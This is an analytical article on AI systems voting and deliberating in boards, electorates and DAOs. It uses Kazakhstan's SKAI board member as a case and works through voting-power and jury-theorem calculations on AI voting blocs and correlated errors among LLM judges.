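# AI participants in human deliberation and voting: concentration of influence and distortion of collective decisions

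## Where AI systems take part in collective decisions, and what distortion means

Boards, committees, electorates and online organisations reach decisions by discussing a question and then voting on it. Until recently only people took part, but AI systems now do so in some of these bodies. A prominent example is SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence), which is built on a language model and has a seat on the board of Samruk-Kazyna ("the Fund"), Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund. The Fund has $96 billion in assets, according to *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna* (Kemelova, 2026).

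SKAI is an example of an AI participant, meaning an AI system that votes, proposes, comments or argues within a group's decision procedure, either as a member itself or on someone else's behalf. One worry is that AI participants concentrate influence over a group's decisions in fewer hands. A separate worry is that they distort decisions, moving them away from what the people in the group would have chosen. AI participants can also improve decisions, so we need careful definitions to tell distortion from improvement.

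### SKAI's seat and its vote

The government of Kazakhstan, as the Fund's only shareholder, elected SKAI to the board on 26 September 2025. Six days later the Fund presented it to President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev. The announcement, Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025), introduced SKAI as a digital independent director "with voting rights". SKAI analyses the Fund's internal rules, outside regulations, the board's decisions since 2008 and other papers from the Fund's archive. The model underneath is Alem LLM, a Kazakh language model. It runs on a supercomputer that belongs to Kazakhtelecom, a company in the Fund's own portfolio, so the data stays in the country. The vote was to cover strategic, financial and governance decisions, according to Marabai, in *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?*

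SKAI attended its first board meeting in October 2025, with Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov in the chair. Samruk-Kazyna's *Olzhas Bektenov to Hold a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025) reports that SKAI presented procurement figures. The Fund's purchases from domestic producers had risen 75% in nine months, from 411 billion tenge to 721 billion, and SKAI forecast that the year's total would be well above the plan. The same account lists 414 contracts with 516 producers for the earlier period. Having fewer contracts than producers looks like a mistake, though nobody outside the Fund can tell whether SKAI or the press office made it. The government's version, Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors*, has the same numbers. Neither account mentions a vote by SKAI, and the meeting ended with instructions to the Fund's management.

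Someone has probably filed a ballot in SKAI's name on the board of Samruk-Kazyna, which decides by simple majority. The chapter *Board of Directors and its Committees* in the Fund's annual report lists each director's attendance but no individual votes. According to the report, SKAI attended six of the seven meetings held between its election and the end of 2025. In the whole of 2025, the board met in person only five times and held its other 16 meetings by absentee ballot, meaning that directors sent in their votes without gathering. SKAI must therefore have taken part in at least one absentee meeting, which directors usually do by returning a ballot.

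No known public record shows how any such ballot went, or that SKAI's vote has ever decided anything. For most of that autumn the board consisted of six people and SKAI, so if everyone voted, SKAI could have decided a question only when the people split three to three. Such splits are probably uncommon on a board that the government elects and the prime minister chairs.

It is also doubtful that SKAI's vote is legally valid. Kazakhstan's law on joint-stock companies (Adilet) allows only individuals to sit on a board and forbids directors to transfer their functions to anyone else. The Fund has its own law, *On Sovereign Wealth Fund* (Adilet, 2012), but ordinary company law applies wherever that law has no different rule. When an association of minority shareholders raised the matter, the Fund cited Article 8 of its own law, which says that its board consists of a chairman and members elected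 by its sole shareholder, the government. Ospanov (2025) replies in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors* that Article 8 specifies who elects the directors but not who may be one. That reading seems stronger, because if Article 8 overrode the rule about individuals, the government could presumably elect a company to the board as well.

Ospanov also asks who would sign SKAI's absentee ballots, since signing for a director resembles the transfer of functions that the law forbids. There is no known court ruling on these questions, and there may never be one, because only a shareholder, or a director who was absent or voted against, can challenge a board decision. The only shareholder is the government, which elected SKAI.

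SKAI has kept its seat but is now listed as a member rather than an independent director, the position the Fund had reported to the Kazakhstan Stock Exchange (KASE). In the Fund's sustainability report for 2025, under Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors*, the four independent directors are all human and SKAI is listed simply as one of the board's eight members. KASE's May 2026 notice, *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed* (2026), puts the board at "eight people", which is correct only if SKAI is counted. SKAI was still on the Fund's website in August 2026, in the list headed Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors*. More changes may follow. On 1 December 2026 the Fund got a new chief executive, and Tokayev, who complained of ineffective boards of directors, gave the government a month to prepare a reform package, as Kemelova reports.

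### Five roles

AI systems can take five roles in collective decisions, and the most visible is a seat with a vote. SKAI was not the first to hold one. Fergana News traces the idea to 2014, when Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong firm, gave an algorithm called VITAL a vote on its investments.

An AI delegate votes, or recommends a vote, on behalf of a particular person or organisation. For example, a shareholder with forty resolutions to vote on might tell a model what she cares about and let it fill in her ballot. The number of votes stays the same, but the model now works out how to cast hers.

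A proposer or commenter has no vote but tries to influence the people who do by giving them text to read. For instance, a company might use a model to write two hundred objections to a draft planning rule. A discussant joins the meeting itself. Aiden Insight, a product of the Abu Dhabi company G42, has been an observer on the board of International Holding Company since 2024. It cannot vote, but Ospanov describes how it follows the live discussion, picks out themes, and offers analysis and recommendations.

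The last role is drafter or mediator, in which the system works with the group's own words. For example, it might read what each member of a citizens' panel wrote about a new road and draft a joint statement for the panel to accept or amend.

One system can hold several of these roles at once, and its official role may not be the most important. SKAI has a member's seat, but it acted as a discussant in the only meeting the Fund has described in any detail. That role may well carry more influence than its vote, which is one of eight, because a procurement figure it provides reaches every director and all of them may rely on it. The Fund also describes uses of AI that don't require a seat. Samruk-Kazyna's *Artificial Intelligence as a Strategic Tool* now presents SKAI mostly as a platform that analyses past decisions and the investment portfolio for the board. The Fund also plans to extend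 related AI assistants to the companies it owns, and within two years it wants AI to play a supporting part in up to 70% of decisions.

### Voting, deliberation, delegation and DAOs

A voting rule is a procedure that turns ballots into a decision. Under simple majority, a proposal passes if more than half the votes are for it. A supermajority rule requires a larger share, such as two thirds, and so protects the status quo, the state of affairs that continues if the proposal fails. Rules also differ in how many votes each voter has. Each director on a board usually has one vote, while shareholders normally have one vote per share, so a large owner can outvote a thousand small ones.

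With three or more options the choice of rule can change the winner even though nobody changes their mind. Suppose nine people choose between A, B and C:

| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 3 | C | B | A |
| 2 | B | C | A |

If everyone names one favourite, A wins with four votes. In head-to-head votes, however, B beats A by five to four and C by six to three, so a majority prefers B to each of the others even though B came last on the first count. Because the voting rule alone can change the winner, a surprising result in a group with an AI participant is not by itself evidence against the AI. To see what the AI changed, one has to compare the outcomes with and without it under the same rule.

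Deliberation is discussion in which members exchange reasons before a decision. It can change what people want as well as what they believe, so an AI system with no vote can still affect the result. Groups often vote without deliberating. For example, when the Fund's directors vote by absentee ballot, they don't meet to discuss the matter, although a committee may have discussed it first.

Delegation means having someone else cast one's vote, and the instructions determine how much that person decides. A shareholder can tell a representative exactly how to vote on every item or leave the representative to judge. Under the Adilet text of Kazakhstan's company law, shareholders may generally vote through a representative, but if the representative is an employee of the company, the shareholder must give clear voting instructions on every agenda item. Directors may not delegate at all, presumably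 because shareholders elect them for their own judgement. AI delegates vary in the same way, from a program that submits a ballot its owner has already filled in to a model that reads the proposals and decides how to vote.

Delegation is common in decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which are run through votes on a blockchain, a shared record that no single computer controls. Members usually have votes in proportion to the digital tokens they hold. They vote on matters such as how to spend shared funds, and in some DAOs software carries out the result automatically. Anyone who can buy tokens can usually join, often without giving a name. Many holders never read the proposals, so they pass their votes to delegates, and some delegates are now AI systems.

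### Two standards for judging a decision

Whether an AI participant makes a collective decision worse depends on what makes the decision good, and there are two common views of this. On the first, a good decision gives each member's preferences their due weight, and there is no further question of whether it is correct. A town choosing between a swimming pool and a library is close to this case. On the second, a good decision is a correct one. Jurors decide whether the defendant committed the crime, and convicting an innocent person is a bad decision however many of them wanted it. On this view, having many voters is valuable because it can make the decision more accurate. Condorcet's jury theorem gives conditions under which a majority vote is more likely to be correct when the group of independent voters is larger.

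The same AI vote can help by one standard and harm by the other. Suppose five neighbours own a building together and vote on replacing its gas boiler with heat pumps. The motion needs more than half of the votes cast. Three want the pumps because they dislike burning gas, and they accept that the pumps may cost more than they save. The other two are against, so the motion passes three to two.

An AI participant then joins as a sixth voter. It forecasts costs very well and votes on cost alone. It correctly forecasts that the pumps will never pay for themselves and votes no, so the motion fails three to three and the boiler stays. The AI's vote corrected the group's answer if the question was whether heat pumps would save money. But if the question was what the owners wanted, it blocked the pumps even though three of the five owners knew the price and still wanted them.

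The conflict disappears if the three neighbours supported the pumps only because they wrongly believed the pumps would save money. With the right figures they would have voted no, so the AI vote brings the result closer both to their informed wishes and to the truth. The two standards conflict only where people want something for reasons that the factual question does not cover. In the original example, the neighbours would also have done better if they had received the forecast as advice, without a sixth vote, since they could have considered the cost and bought the pumps anyway.

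Most real bodies mix the two, and their founding rules often give some indication of the balance. According to the text of its law on Adilet, Samruk-Kazyna's purpose is to increase national wealth by raising the long-term value of its companies, and it must observe the interests of the state as sole shareholder. The directors' own preferences are irrelevant to that purpose. Whether an investment raises long-term value has a right answer, even if nobody learns it for ten years, so a voter that forecasts well has a better case for a seat on that board than for a vote in a national election.

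### Concentration of influence and distortion

Concentration of influence means that a few actors hold a large share of the power over a group's decisions, whether or not they use it. One measure is voting power, the probability that a voter or bloc decides the outcome, given an assumption about how the others vote. A bloc is a set of voters who always vote the same way. The actors who hold the power may not take part in the decision directly. When an AI system participates, they can include the model provider (the company or group that trains or runs the model) or whoever writes the system's instructions.

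Distortion is the gap between what a mixed group of people and AI systems decides and what a stated standard calls for, such as the informed wishes of the human members. A yes-or-no decision either matches the standard or doesn't, so distortion over a long series of votes is the share that don't match. For a number, such as a budget, distortion is the distance from the number the standard calls for. Suppose a committee's members would want to spend 100 if they were well informed, but they are badly informed and would settle on 80 on their own. With an AI participant they settle on 95, so the AI participant has reduced the distortion from 20 to 5. Because groups of people also reach distorted decisions on their own, the fair comparison is with what the group would have decided without the AI participant.

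"Distortion" has a different meaning in social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups combine individual preferences. There, a voting rule's distortion is the largest possible ratio of the total welfare voters would get from the best option to the total welfare they get from the option the rule picks.

Influence can become concentrated without distorting decisions. Suppose sixty of an association's hundred members vote through AI delegates that all run on one provider's model. If every delegate votes exactly as its owner would have, there is no distortion, but the provider could now shift sixty votes with one software update. Distortion can also occur when power is evenly spread, as in the heat pump example. The AI participant had one vote in six, the same as each neighbour, but the result was still distorted by the standard of the owners' wishes.

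Any distortion by SKAI can't be measured yet, because that would require both the votes and some idea of what the human directors would have done without it. Concentration is easier to reason about. The media analyst Vyacheslav Polovinko told Fergana News that SKAI has only one vote and that people will write its prompts, in a form the public will never learn. The board's job includes supervising the Fund's management, and the head of management already sits on it. If staff who answer to him also write SKAI's instructions, management in effect has two of the eight votes on the board that supervises it.

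## How members who vote alike gain power over a majority

If the managers of Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund control SKAI's vote as well as their own, they have two of the board's eight votes. By the usual measure, this gives them slightly more than a quarter of the voting power, because two votes that always go the same way never cancel out. The effect grows quickly with the size of the bloc. Three AI members who always agree can dominate a board of nine, and by a 1946 result, a few thousand can dominate a million people who vote at random. But real electorates don't vote at random, so the claim about a million people is much weaker than the claim about the board.

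### Voting power on a board of nine

Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist, proposed this measure of voting power in 1946. The American lawyer John Banzhaf proposed it again in 1965, so it goes by both names. Calculating a member's voting power requires an assumption about how the other members vote. Penrose assumed that each of them votes yes or no with equal probability and independently of everyone else, as Lindner and Machover (2003) explain in *L S Penrose’s limit theorem*. Every combination of their votes is then equally likely, so you can find a member's power by counting combinations.

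On a board of nine people where a motion needs five votes, a member decides the outcome when the other eight split four to four. Eight people can vote in 256 ways, and 70 of those have exactly four yes votes, so each member's power is 70/256, or about 0.27.

Now suppose that three of the nine members are copies of one AI model and always vote the same way. The six people can vote in 64 ways. If two, three or four of them vote yes, the motion passes with the bloc's support and fails without it. That happens in 15 + 20 + 15 = 50 of the 64 cases, so the bloc's power is 50/64, or 0.78.

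A person on this board decides the outcome only when exactly four of the other eight votes are yes. If the bloc votes yes, exactly one of the other five people must also vote yes. If the bloc votes no, exactly four of them must vote yes. In either case, this happens in 5 of the 32 ways those five people can vote, so each person's power is 5/32, or about 0.16. The bloc has three times as many votes as a person but five times the power.

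Most of that advantage comes from what the people lose. The bloc's 0.78 is in fact slightly less than three times the 0.27 that a member had before. But each person's power has dropped from 0.27 to 0.16, because a single vote matters only when the rest are evenly balanced, and three votes that move together make an even balance rarer. The same calculation for other bloc sizes shows how steep the change is:

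| AI copies among nine members | Power of the bloc | Power of each person | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.16 | 5 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 15 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | – |

*Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gelman, 2003) analyzes the same board with a bloc of three people, who vote among themselves and then all vote the way their majority chose. The bloc decides the board's outcome with probability 0.78. Each member decides it only if the other two also disagree, which halves the probability to 0.39. This is still higher than the 0.27 for a member voting alone, so people have a reason to form blocs. Copies of one model have no internal vote, so whoever determines the model's answer has the whole 0.78.

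Controlling a set of AI copies removes two limits on human blocs. In a large body of n voters, Gelman finds that members do best in a bloc of about 1.4 times the square root of n, since each extra member dilutes everyone's say within it. Human blocs also tend to be unstable. Outsiders can respond by forming their own, and if all nine board members end up in three blocs of three, each member has a power of 0.25, which is less than they would have with no blocs at all. Someone who controls AI copies doesn't share power with them, so adding another copy never reduces that person's power, and the copies won't leave the bloc.

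### Power without distortion

Power is easy to confuse with success, which is how often a voter ends up on the winning side. If the others vote at random, a voter with power P succeeds with probability (1 + P)/2, because the voter always wins when decisive and wins half the time otherwise. The bloc of three therefore succeeds 89% of the time, and each of the six people succeeds 58% of the time. If the six people decided alone and tossed a coin to settle ties, each would succeed 66% of the time.

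That 66% is the highest average they can reach. *A probabilistic synopsis of binary decision rules* (Ruff and Pukelsheim, 2010) proves that no yes-or-no rule produces a larger average surplus of satisfied over dissatisfied voters than simple majority. A bloc that votes without regard to what the people want can only reduce that surplus.

How much the bloc distorts decisions depends on which way it votes. Of the 50 cases in which it is decisive, 20 are ties among the six people and 30 are splits of four to two. If the bloc votes independently of the people, it sides with the two in half of those 30 cases, so the board decides against the majority of its human members in 15 of 64 cases, or 23%. If the bloc always votes with the human majority, this never happens. Power is just as concentrated, because the bloc could still have overturned the majority in the same 30 cases, but decisions are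 not distorted when judged by what most of the people wanted.

Voting alike also makes influence hard to detect from a voting record. Grimmett's *On Influence and Compromise in Two-Tier Voting Systems* distinguishes absolute from conditional influence. Absolute influence is the probability that changing a vote would change the result. Conditional influence is how much more likely a yes result is when the voter votes yes than when the voter votes no. The two are equal if everyone votes independently, but they can differ otherwise. For example, an AI member that always sides with a large human majority will always be on the winning side, even if its vote never affected the result. To find out whether it did, one has to recount each decision with the AI's vote reversed.

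### Larger bodies and rival blocs

A bloc can dominate a voting body without holding a majority of its votes. *Voting Power and Voting Blocs* (Leech and Leech, 2004) calculates the power of a bloc in a legislature of 100 members where 51 votes are needed to pass a motion. The bloc's power gets very close to 1 long before it has a majority, and the independent members have almost none once the bloc has more than about 20 votes. On the same assumptions, a bloc of 20 decides about 97% of motions, because the other 80 members usually split evenly enough for 20 votes to determine the result.

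Leech and Leech find that two blocs of similar size greatly reduce each other's power, while a clearly larger bloc still dominates. If a legislature has two blocs of 40 members each and 20 independents, the independents decide the vote whenever the blocs disagree, so each bloc's power is only 0.5. Each independent's power is about 0.09, slightly more than the 0.08 it would be without blocs. Two AI models could therefore be much less dangerous to a human minority than one, provided that the models vote independently. If they usually agree, they are in effect one bloc of 80.

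Where votes are weighted, one large holder can act as a bloc without any copies. *Power Indices in Large Voting Bodies* (Leech, 2010) estimates the voting power of shareholders in companies listed in London. At one of them, Conder Group, the largest shareholder had 35% of the votes and 92% of the voting power, while the second largest had 12.5% of the votes and only 0.3% of the power. These figures depend partly on the measure used. The Shapley–Shubik index, which rests on a different model of how coalitions form, gives the largest shareholder 51% of the power. At another company, Aurora, the largest shareholder had about 3% of the votes and about 3% of the power on both measures. Shares of power differed substantially from shares of votes only where one holder was much larger than the rest. An AI delegate that votes for many token holders in a DAO could be in the same position as Conder's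 largest shareholder, even if no single token holder is.

### A thousand votes against a million

Penrose's reasoning extends to electorates of any size. Suppose n people vote at random and a bloc of b other voters wants a motion to pass. Let D be the number of yes votes minus the number of no votes among the n people. Each of them adds either 1 or −1 to D with equal probability, so D averages zero and has a standard deviation of √n. When n is large, D approximately follows the normal distribution, or bell curve.

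The motion passes if D + b is above zero, that is, if the people's margin against it is smaller than the bloc. The probability of this is about Φ(b/√n), where Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity is less than z standard deviations above its average. By symmetry, the bloc is equally likely to defeat a motion it opposes. The bloc decides the outcome whenever the people's margin in either direction is smaller than b, so its voting power is about 2Φ(b/√n) − 1.

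If a million people vote independently and each is equally likely to vote yes or no, the standard deviation of the margin between yes and no votes is √n, or 1,000 votes. A bloc of 1,000 people who all vote the same way would then get its way with probability Φ(1), or 84%, and a bloc of 2,000 with probability Φ(2), or 98%.

| Bloc, against 1,000,000 random voters | Gets its way | Decides the outcome | Power each person keeps |
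|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 54% | 8% | 99.5% |
| 1,000 | 84% | 68% | 61% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 95% | 14% |

The last column compares each person's power with what it would be without the bloc. With a bloc of 2,000 votes, 0.2 percent of the total, everyone else loses most of their power.

A bloc of about 1,000 members who vote alike can overturn the result among a million people who vote at random, because random votes nearly cancel out and typically leave a margin of only around 1,000. If the bloc's members also voted at random, the margin among them would typically be about 32 (the square root of 1,000), roughly a thirtieth of what they contribute by voting alike.

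A bloc much smaller than √n has no special advantage. A bloc of 100 has almost exactly 100 times the power of one person, and the people lose almost none of their power. This fits the limit theorem, which Lindner and Machover prove for some special cases. Under the theorem, the ratio of two voters' powers approaches the ratio of their votes as the electorate grows and each voter's number of votes stays fixed.

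### What happens when people lean one way

The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that people are evenly divided. If 52% of the million favour one side, that side leads by 520,000 votes to 480,000. A bloc on the other side then needs more than 40,000 votes to overturn the result, so the bloc of 2,000, which seemed almost certain to win, has no real chance.

People may lean one way even when nobody knows in advance which way it will be. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, mention a simple alternative in which everyone votes yes with the same probability, but that probability is uncertain. It might average 50% with a standard deviation of five percentage points. The standard deviation of the margin among a million people is then about 100,000 votes instead of 1,000. A bloc of 1,000 decides the outcome only 0.8% of the time, down from 68%,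 and a bloc of 2,000 decides it 1.6% of the time. Each vote in the bloc has roughly the same power as a vote outside it, and nobody outside the bloc loses a noticeable amount of power.

Gelman and colleagues also compared the random-voting model with real elections. If people voted at random, the typical margin as a share of the vote would shrink with the square root of the electorate, so a state with 100 times as many voters would have margins a tenth as large. In state-level results for US presidential elections from 1960 to 2000, margins shrank far more slowly. The best-fitting exponent was −0.16, compared with −0.5 under random voting, which means a state with 100 times as many voters would have margins about half as large. They found similarly weak effects of electorate size in elections to state legislatures, the US House and the US Senate, and in European national elections.

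Their explanation is that voters' opinions shift together. A recession or a scandal changes opinion across a whole region or country, and adding more voters who feel the same shift doesn't average it away. To check this, they removed the national swing from each presidential election and shuffled congressional districts at random into imaginary states, which also removed regional swings. The exponent was then −0.494, almost exactly the value expected under random voting. This is strong evidence that shared swings make the model fail.

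A thousand AI votes could not control a million human ones in an ordinary election, but they could decide an unusually close one. George W. Bush won Florida by 537 votes in 2000, so another 1,000 votes for Al Gore would have reversed the result, whether they came from an AI bloc or from people who had stayed at home.

The result for the small board changes less when opinion leans one way, because six people often split fairly evenly even then. If each of the six votes yes with probability 70%, the bloc of three still decides the outcome 57% of the time, compared with 78% when each is equally likely to vote yes or no. The bloc loses most of its power only when the people nearly always agree. If each votes yes with probability 90%, it decides the outcome 11% of the time. Boards that mostly approve what management proposes are probably close to that case, so an AI bloc would rarely decide the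 outcome there.

### Rules and forecasts

In *The voting power approach* (2003), Felsenthal and Machover say the Penrose measure captures only the part of a voter's power that comes from the decision rule, regardless of who the voters are and what they are voting on. Defenders of the measure say it was never meant to predict elections. Its main use is in designing rules. When the European Union gave France and Italy equal voting weights in its Council of Ministers, it gave them equal power under the rules, though it couldn't make them equally influential in practice.

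They also defend treating every combination of votes as equally likely. With 20 voters, only one combination is a unanimous yes, but 184,756 combinations split ten to ten. They argue that someone who knew nothing about the voters or the issue would be irrational to consider a unanimous yes as likely as an even split.

Gelman and colleagues accept that constitutions should ignore passing political preferences, but object that treating all voters equally doesn't require treating all combinations of votes as equally likely. A model can treat every voter the same way and still allow their opinions to move together, as they do in every electoral system the paper examines. This objection seems right for large electorates, because someone who writes election rules may not know which party will be popular in twenty years but does know that opinion will swing.

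The random voting model is easier to defend for a board than for a large electorate. The evidence against it comes from elections, and Gelman, who rejects it for large electorates, uses it for committees and legislatures. A company considering giving three of its nine board seats to AI members can't know what the board will be voting on in ten years. The figure of 0.78 measures how much control those seats would have if the other six members voted at random, which is useful to know before creating them. It is not a forecast that the AI members will decide 78% of the board's business.

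### Agreement without coordination

These calculations apply whether or not the members of a bloc plan to vote together. Gelman finds that voters who already think alike gain no power from a formal pact, because they would have voted together anyway. Three copies of a model that read the same board papers under the same instructions may all reach the same answer without communicating, and a rule against secret deals between members would not prevent this. The calculations are also the same whether the copies hold legitimate seats or are Sybils, false identities through which one actor casts extra votes.

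Imperfect agreement also gives members this power. Suppose each of the three AI members on the board of nine independently follows a common recommendation 90% of the time and otherwise votes against it. Changing the recommendation then changes the motion's probability of passing by 64 percentage points, compared with 78 when they always follow it. If they follow it only 70% of the time, the change is 33 points. How closely real AI models agree with each other and with people is therefore as important as how many votes they have, and researchers can measure it.

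AI delegates that share a model are not a bloc if each votes faithfully for its owner, but the model's provider could turn them into one with an update. In the earlier example of a 100-member association, the provider could shift 60 votes this way. A bloc of 20 would be enough to decide about 97% of motions if the other 80 members voted at random.

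## Shared errors and the accuracy of a majority

Three AI copies on a board of nine can often overturn a majority of the human members. If the question has a right answer, this could make the board's decisions better or worse, depending on how often the copies are right and whether the members tend to make the same mistakes. Condorcet's jury theorem is the usual starting point for working out which.

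### The jury theorem

Suppose an odd number of people vote on a yes-or-no question, each is right with the same probability above one half, and their errors are independent. By the Condorcet jury theorem, as Karge (2026) states it in *Bridging Dependence*, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and this probability approaches 1. If each person is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right 65% of the time, a majority of nine 73% and a majority of 101 about 98%. If each person is right less than half the time, the majority becomes less likely to be right as the group grows.

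Here, two voters are independent if, once you know the right answer, learning that one got it wrong doesn't change the probability that the other did. Voters can fail this condition without communicating. Two strangers may believe the same false newspaper story, and two copies of a model will usually misread the same document in the same way.

Members of human committees don't make independent errors either. In a cancer diagnosis experiment reported in *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), people working without AI were right 67.8% of the time on average. Majority votes among them were right 70.5% of the time, but would have been right 75.6% of the time if their errors had been independent.

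### The effective number of votes

Error correlation, written ρ, measures how much voters tend to be wrong on the same questions. It is 0 for independent voters and 1 for identical ones. To see what it does to a group, count each vote as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let v be the variance of a single vote. The share of right votes among k independent voters has variance v/k. If every pair of voters has correlation ρ, the variance is v(1 + (k−1)ρ)/k, which is what you would get from a smaller number of independent voters:

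effective number of votes = k / (1 + (k−1)ρ)

Nine voters whose votes have a pairwise correlation (ρ) of 0.1 are worth five independent voters. As the group grows, the effective number of independent voters approaches 1/ρ, so at this correlation a group of any size is worth no more than ten.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to a panel of nine AI judges, which are language models used instead of people to assess text. The models came from seven developers and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and the label most of them chose counted as the right answer.

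The average error correlation between two judges was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 votes. Their majority was right 72% of the time. Kohli also simulated judges with the same error rates at each of three levels of difficulty but with independent errors, and their majority was right about 94% of the time. All nine real judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, while independent judges would all have been wrong on less than one. Two further sets of 1,000 questions gave similar results:

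| | First set | Second set | Third set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes from nine judges | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
| Majority right | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Best single judge right | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |
| Shortfall from independent voting (points) | 22.0 | 14.0 | 7.6 |

On two of the three sets, the best judge alone clearly beat the panel, but an organisation would have needed the right answers to know which judge to appoint.

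Agreement among the judges was also weaker evidence of accuracy than it looked. When all nine gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. Someone who sees only the votes can't tell whether a unanimous panel is right. A divided panel, however, may still have a reliable majority. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate that with 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost never wrong, yet at least two advisers end up on each side in 61% of cases.

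Ambiguity in some of the sentence pairs probably explains only part of Kohli's result. On an ambiguous pair, a shared "error" may be a reasonable reading that most of the annotators didn't choose. But on pairs where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes, and on a separate test with fixed right answers, they were worth 1.99. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference, and asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation. Ten human annotators drawn at random were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, though this estimate is rougher than the figure for the models because it treats the annotators as interchangeable.

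Adding more models doesn't help much. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) ran 32 models on samples from the same three collections and got between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes. They also show that the count depends on the panel's purpose. When the panel is used to reproduce the spread of human opinion rather than to pick one right answer, 32 judges are equivalent to between 2.3 and 3.8 people.

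### Which voters add information

Models from different companies make only partly different mistakes. *SynthAVE* (2026), which uses AI judges to check labels for online shopping, measured an average correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. In Kohli's panel, the difference between same-family and cross-family pairs was much smaller, and the most correlated pair, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from competing companies. Copies of a single model are much more strongly correlated. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) gave hard multiple-choice questions to teams of copies of one small model, and the copies' answers had a correlation of about 0.97 before they communicated. Of the remedies the paper tested, only mixing different models lowered the correlation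 enough to matter.

A panel of models chosen for variety can outperform one chosen for individual accuracy. Li and colleagues started with their five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two with models ranked in roughly the bottom half. In all eight cases, some swaps made the majority more accurate, by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. They used the same questions to choose the swaps and to measure the gain, so the gain on new questions could be smaller.

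The effective number of votes does not measure accuracy. *SynthAVE*'s 21 judges were worth only about 2.6 votes, but together they beat every individual judge. Shu (2026) gives a clearer example in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, where seven models judged whether 3,241 computer programs were correct. Shu then replaced one vote from the majority side with the result of running some of the program's tests. Accuracy rose from 82.4% to 85.6%, all of it from the 16% of cases where the models had split four to three, since changing one vote can't alter any other result. A simpler version that replaced a vote at random also raised accuracy, even though the effective number of votes didn't measurably change. The tests had an unusual advantage, because the full set they came from defined which programs counted as correct. On their own they were right 87.6% of the time, so using them alone would have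 been more accurate than combining them with the models' votes.

### Three copies on a board of nine

Suppose a board has nine members who are each right 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, their majority is right 73% of the time. Suppose three of the members are then replaced with identical copies of an AI model that is right 80% of the time.

When the copies are right, the board needs only two of the six remaining people to be right, which happens 95.9% of the time. When the copies are wrong, it needs five of the six, which happens 23.3% of the time. The board is therefore right with probability 0.8 × 0.959 + 0.2 × 0.233, or 81%. If the copies are right only half the time, the same calculation gives 60%, which is no better than asking one person.

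Replacing three people with three equally accurate copies lowers the board's accuracy from 73% to 67%, because the board loses three separate opinions and gains one that counts three times. The copies have to be right about 69% of the time to keep the board's accuracy at 73%. By the formula, six people and three equally accurate copies are equivalent to 5.4 independent votes, and five independent people would do about as well, at 68%.

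Shared errors make the board less accurate even when the AI is good. With three different models, each right 80% of the time and with independent errors, the board would have been right 86% of the time. With three copies of the same model, it is right 81% of the time, barely better than the 80% it would get by always following the AI.

### Weighting votes by competence

If some members are more accurate than others, counting their votes equally wastes information. Suppose that errors are independent, that both answers are equally likely before anyone votes, and that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. A vote from someone who is right with probability p multiplies the odds in favour of their answer by p/(1−p). The factors from several votes multiply, so their logarithms add. The most accurate rule therefore gives each voter a weight of log(p/(1−p)), the log-odds of being right, and picks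 the side with the larger total.

A person who is right 60% of the time gets a weight of log 1.5, or 0.41. An AI that is right 80% of the time gets log 4, or 1.39, which is 3.4 times as much. The table compares giving the AI three votes alongside six people with giving it the best weight:

| AI is right | Board's accuracy if the AI has three votes | Best weight for the AI, in human votes | Board's accuracy with that weight |
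|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 0 | 68% |
| 60% | 67% | 1 | 71% |
| 70% | 74% | 2.1 | 74% |
| 80% | 81% | 3.4 | 81% |
| 90% | 89% | 5.4 | 90% |

For an AI that is right 80% of the time, three votes happens to work as well as the ideal weight. With either weight, the AI outvotes a four-to-two majority of the people but loses to a five-to-one majority. The board is then right 81% of the time, and no other rule could do better with these seven opinions. The board could reach 83% by keeping all nine people and adding the AI with a weight of 3.4. If the AI is right half the time, its ideal weight is zero.

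Log-odds weights have two practical problems. They assume that members err independently, so a board that treated the three copies as separate members would give each of them 3.4 votes. Together the copies would have more than ten votes against the people's six, and the board would always follow the AI. The board also has to know how accurate each member is on the questions it faces. If it assumed the AI was 80% accurate when it was only 50% accurate, it would get the 60% result in the first row.

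Weighting helps even less when the voters share errors. Kohli weighted each judge by its accuracy on other questions with known answers, and the panel's accuracy rose from 72.0% to 72.2%. The best reliable method across four sets of questions closed only about 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent voting would achieve. If nearly all the judges get the same question wrong, no reasonable set of weights will correct the panel's answer.

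### An AI that advises without voting

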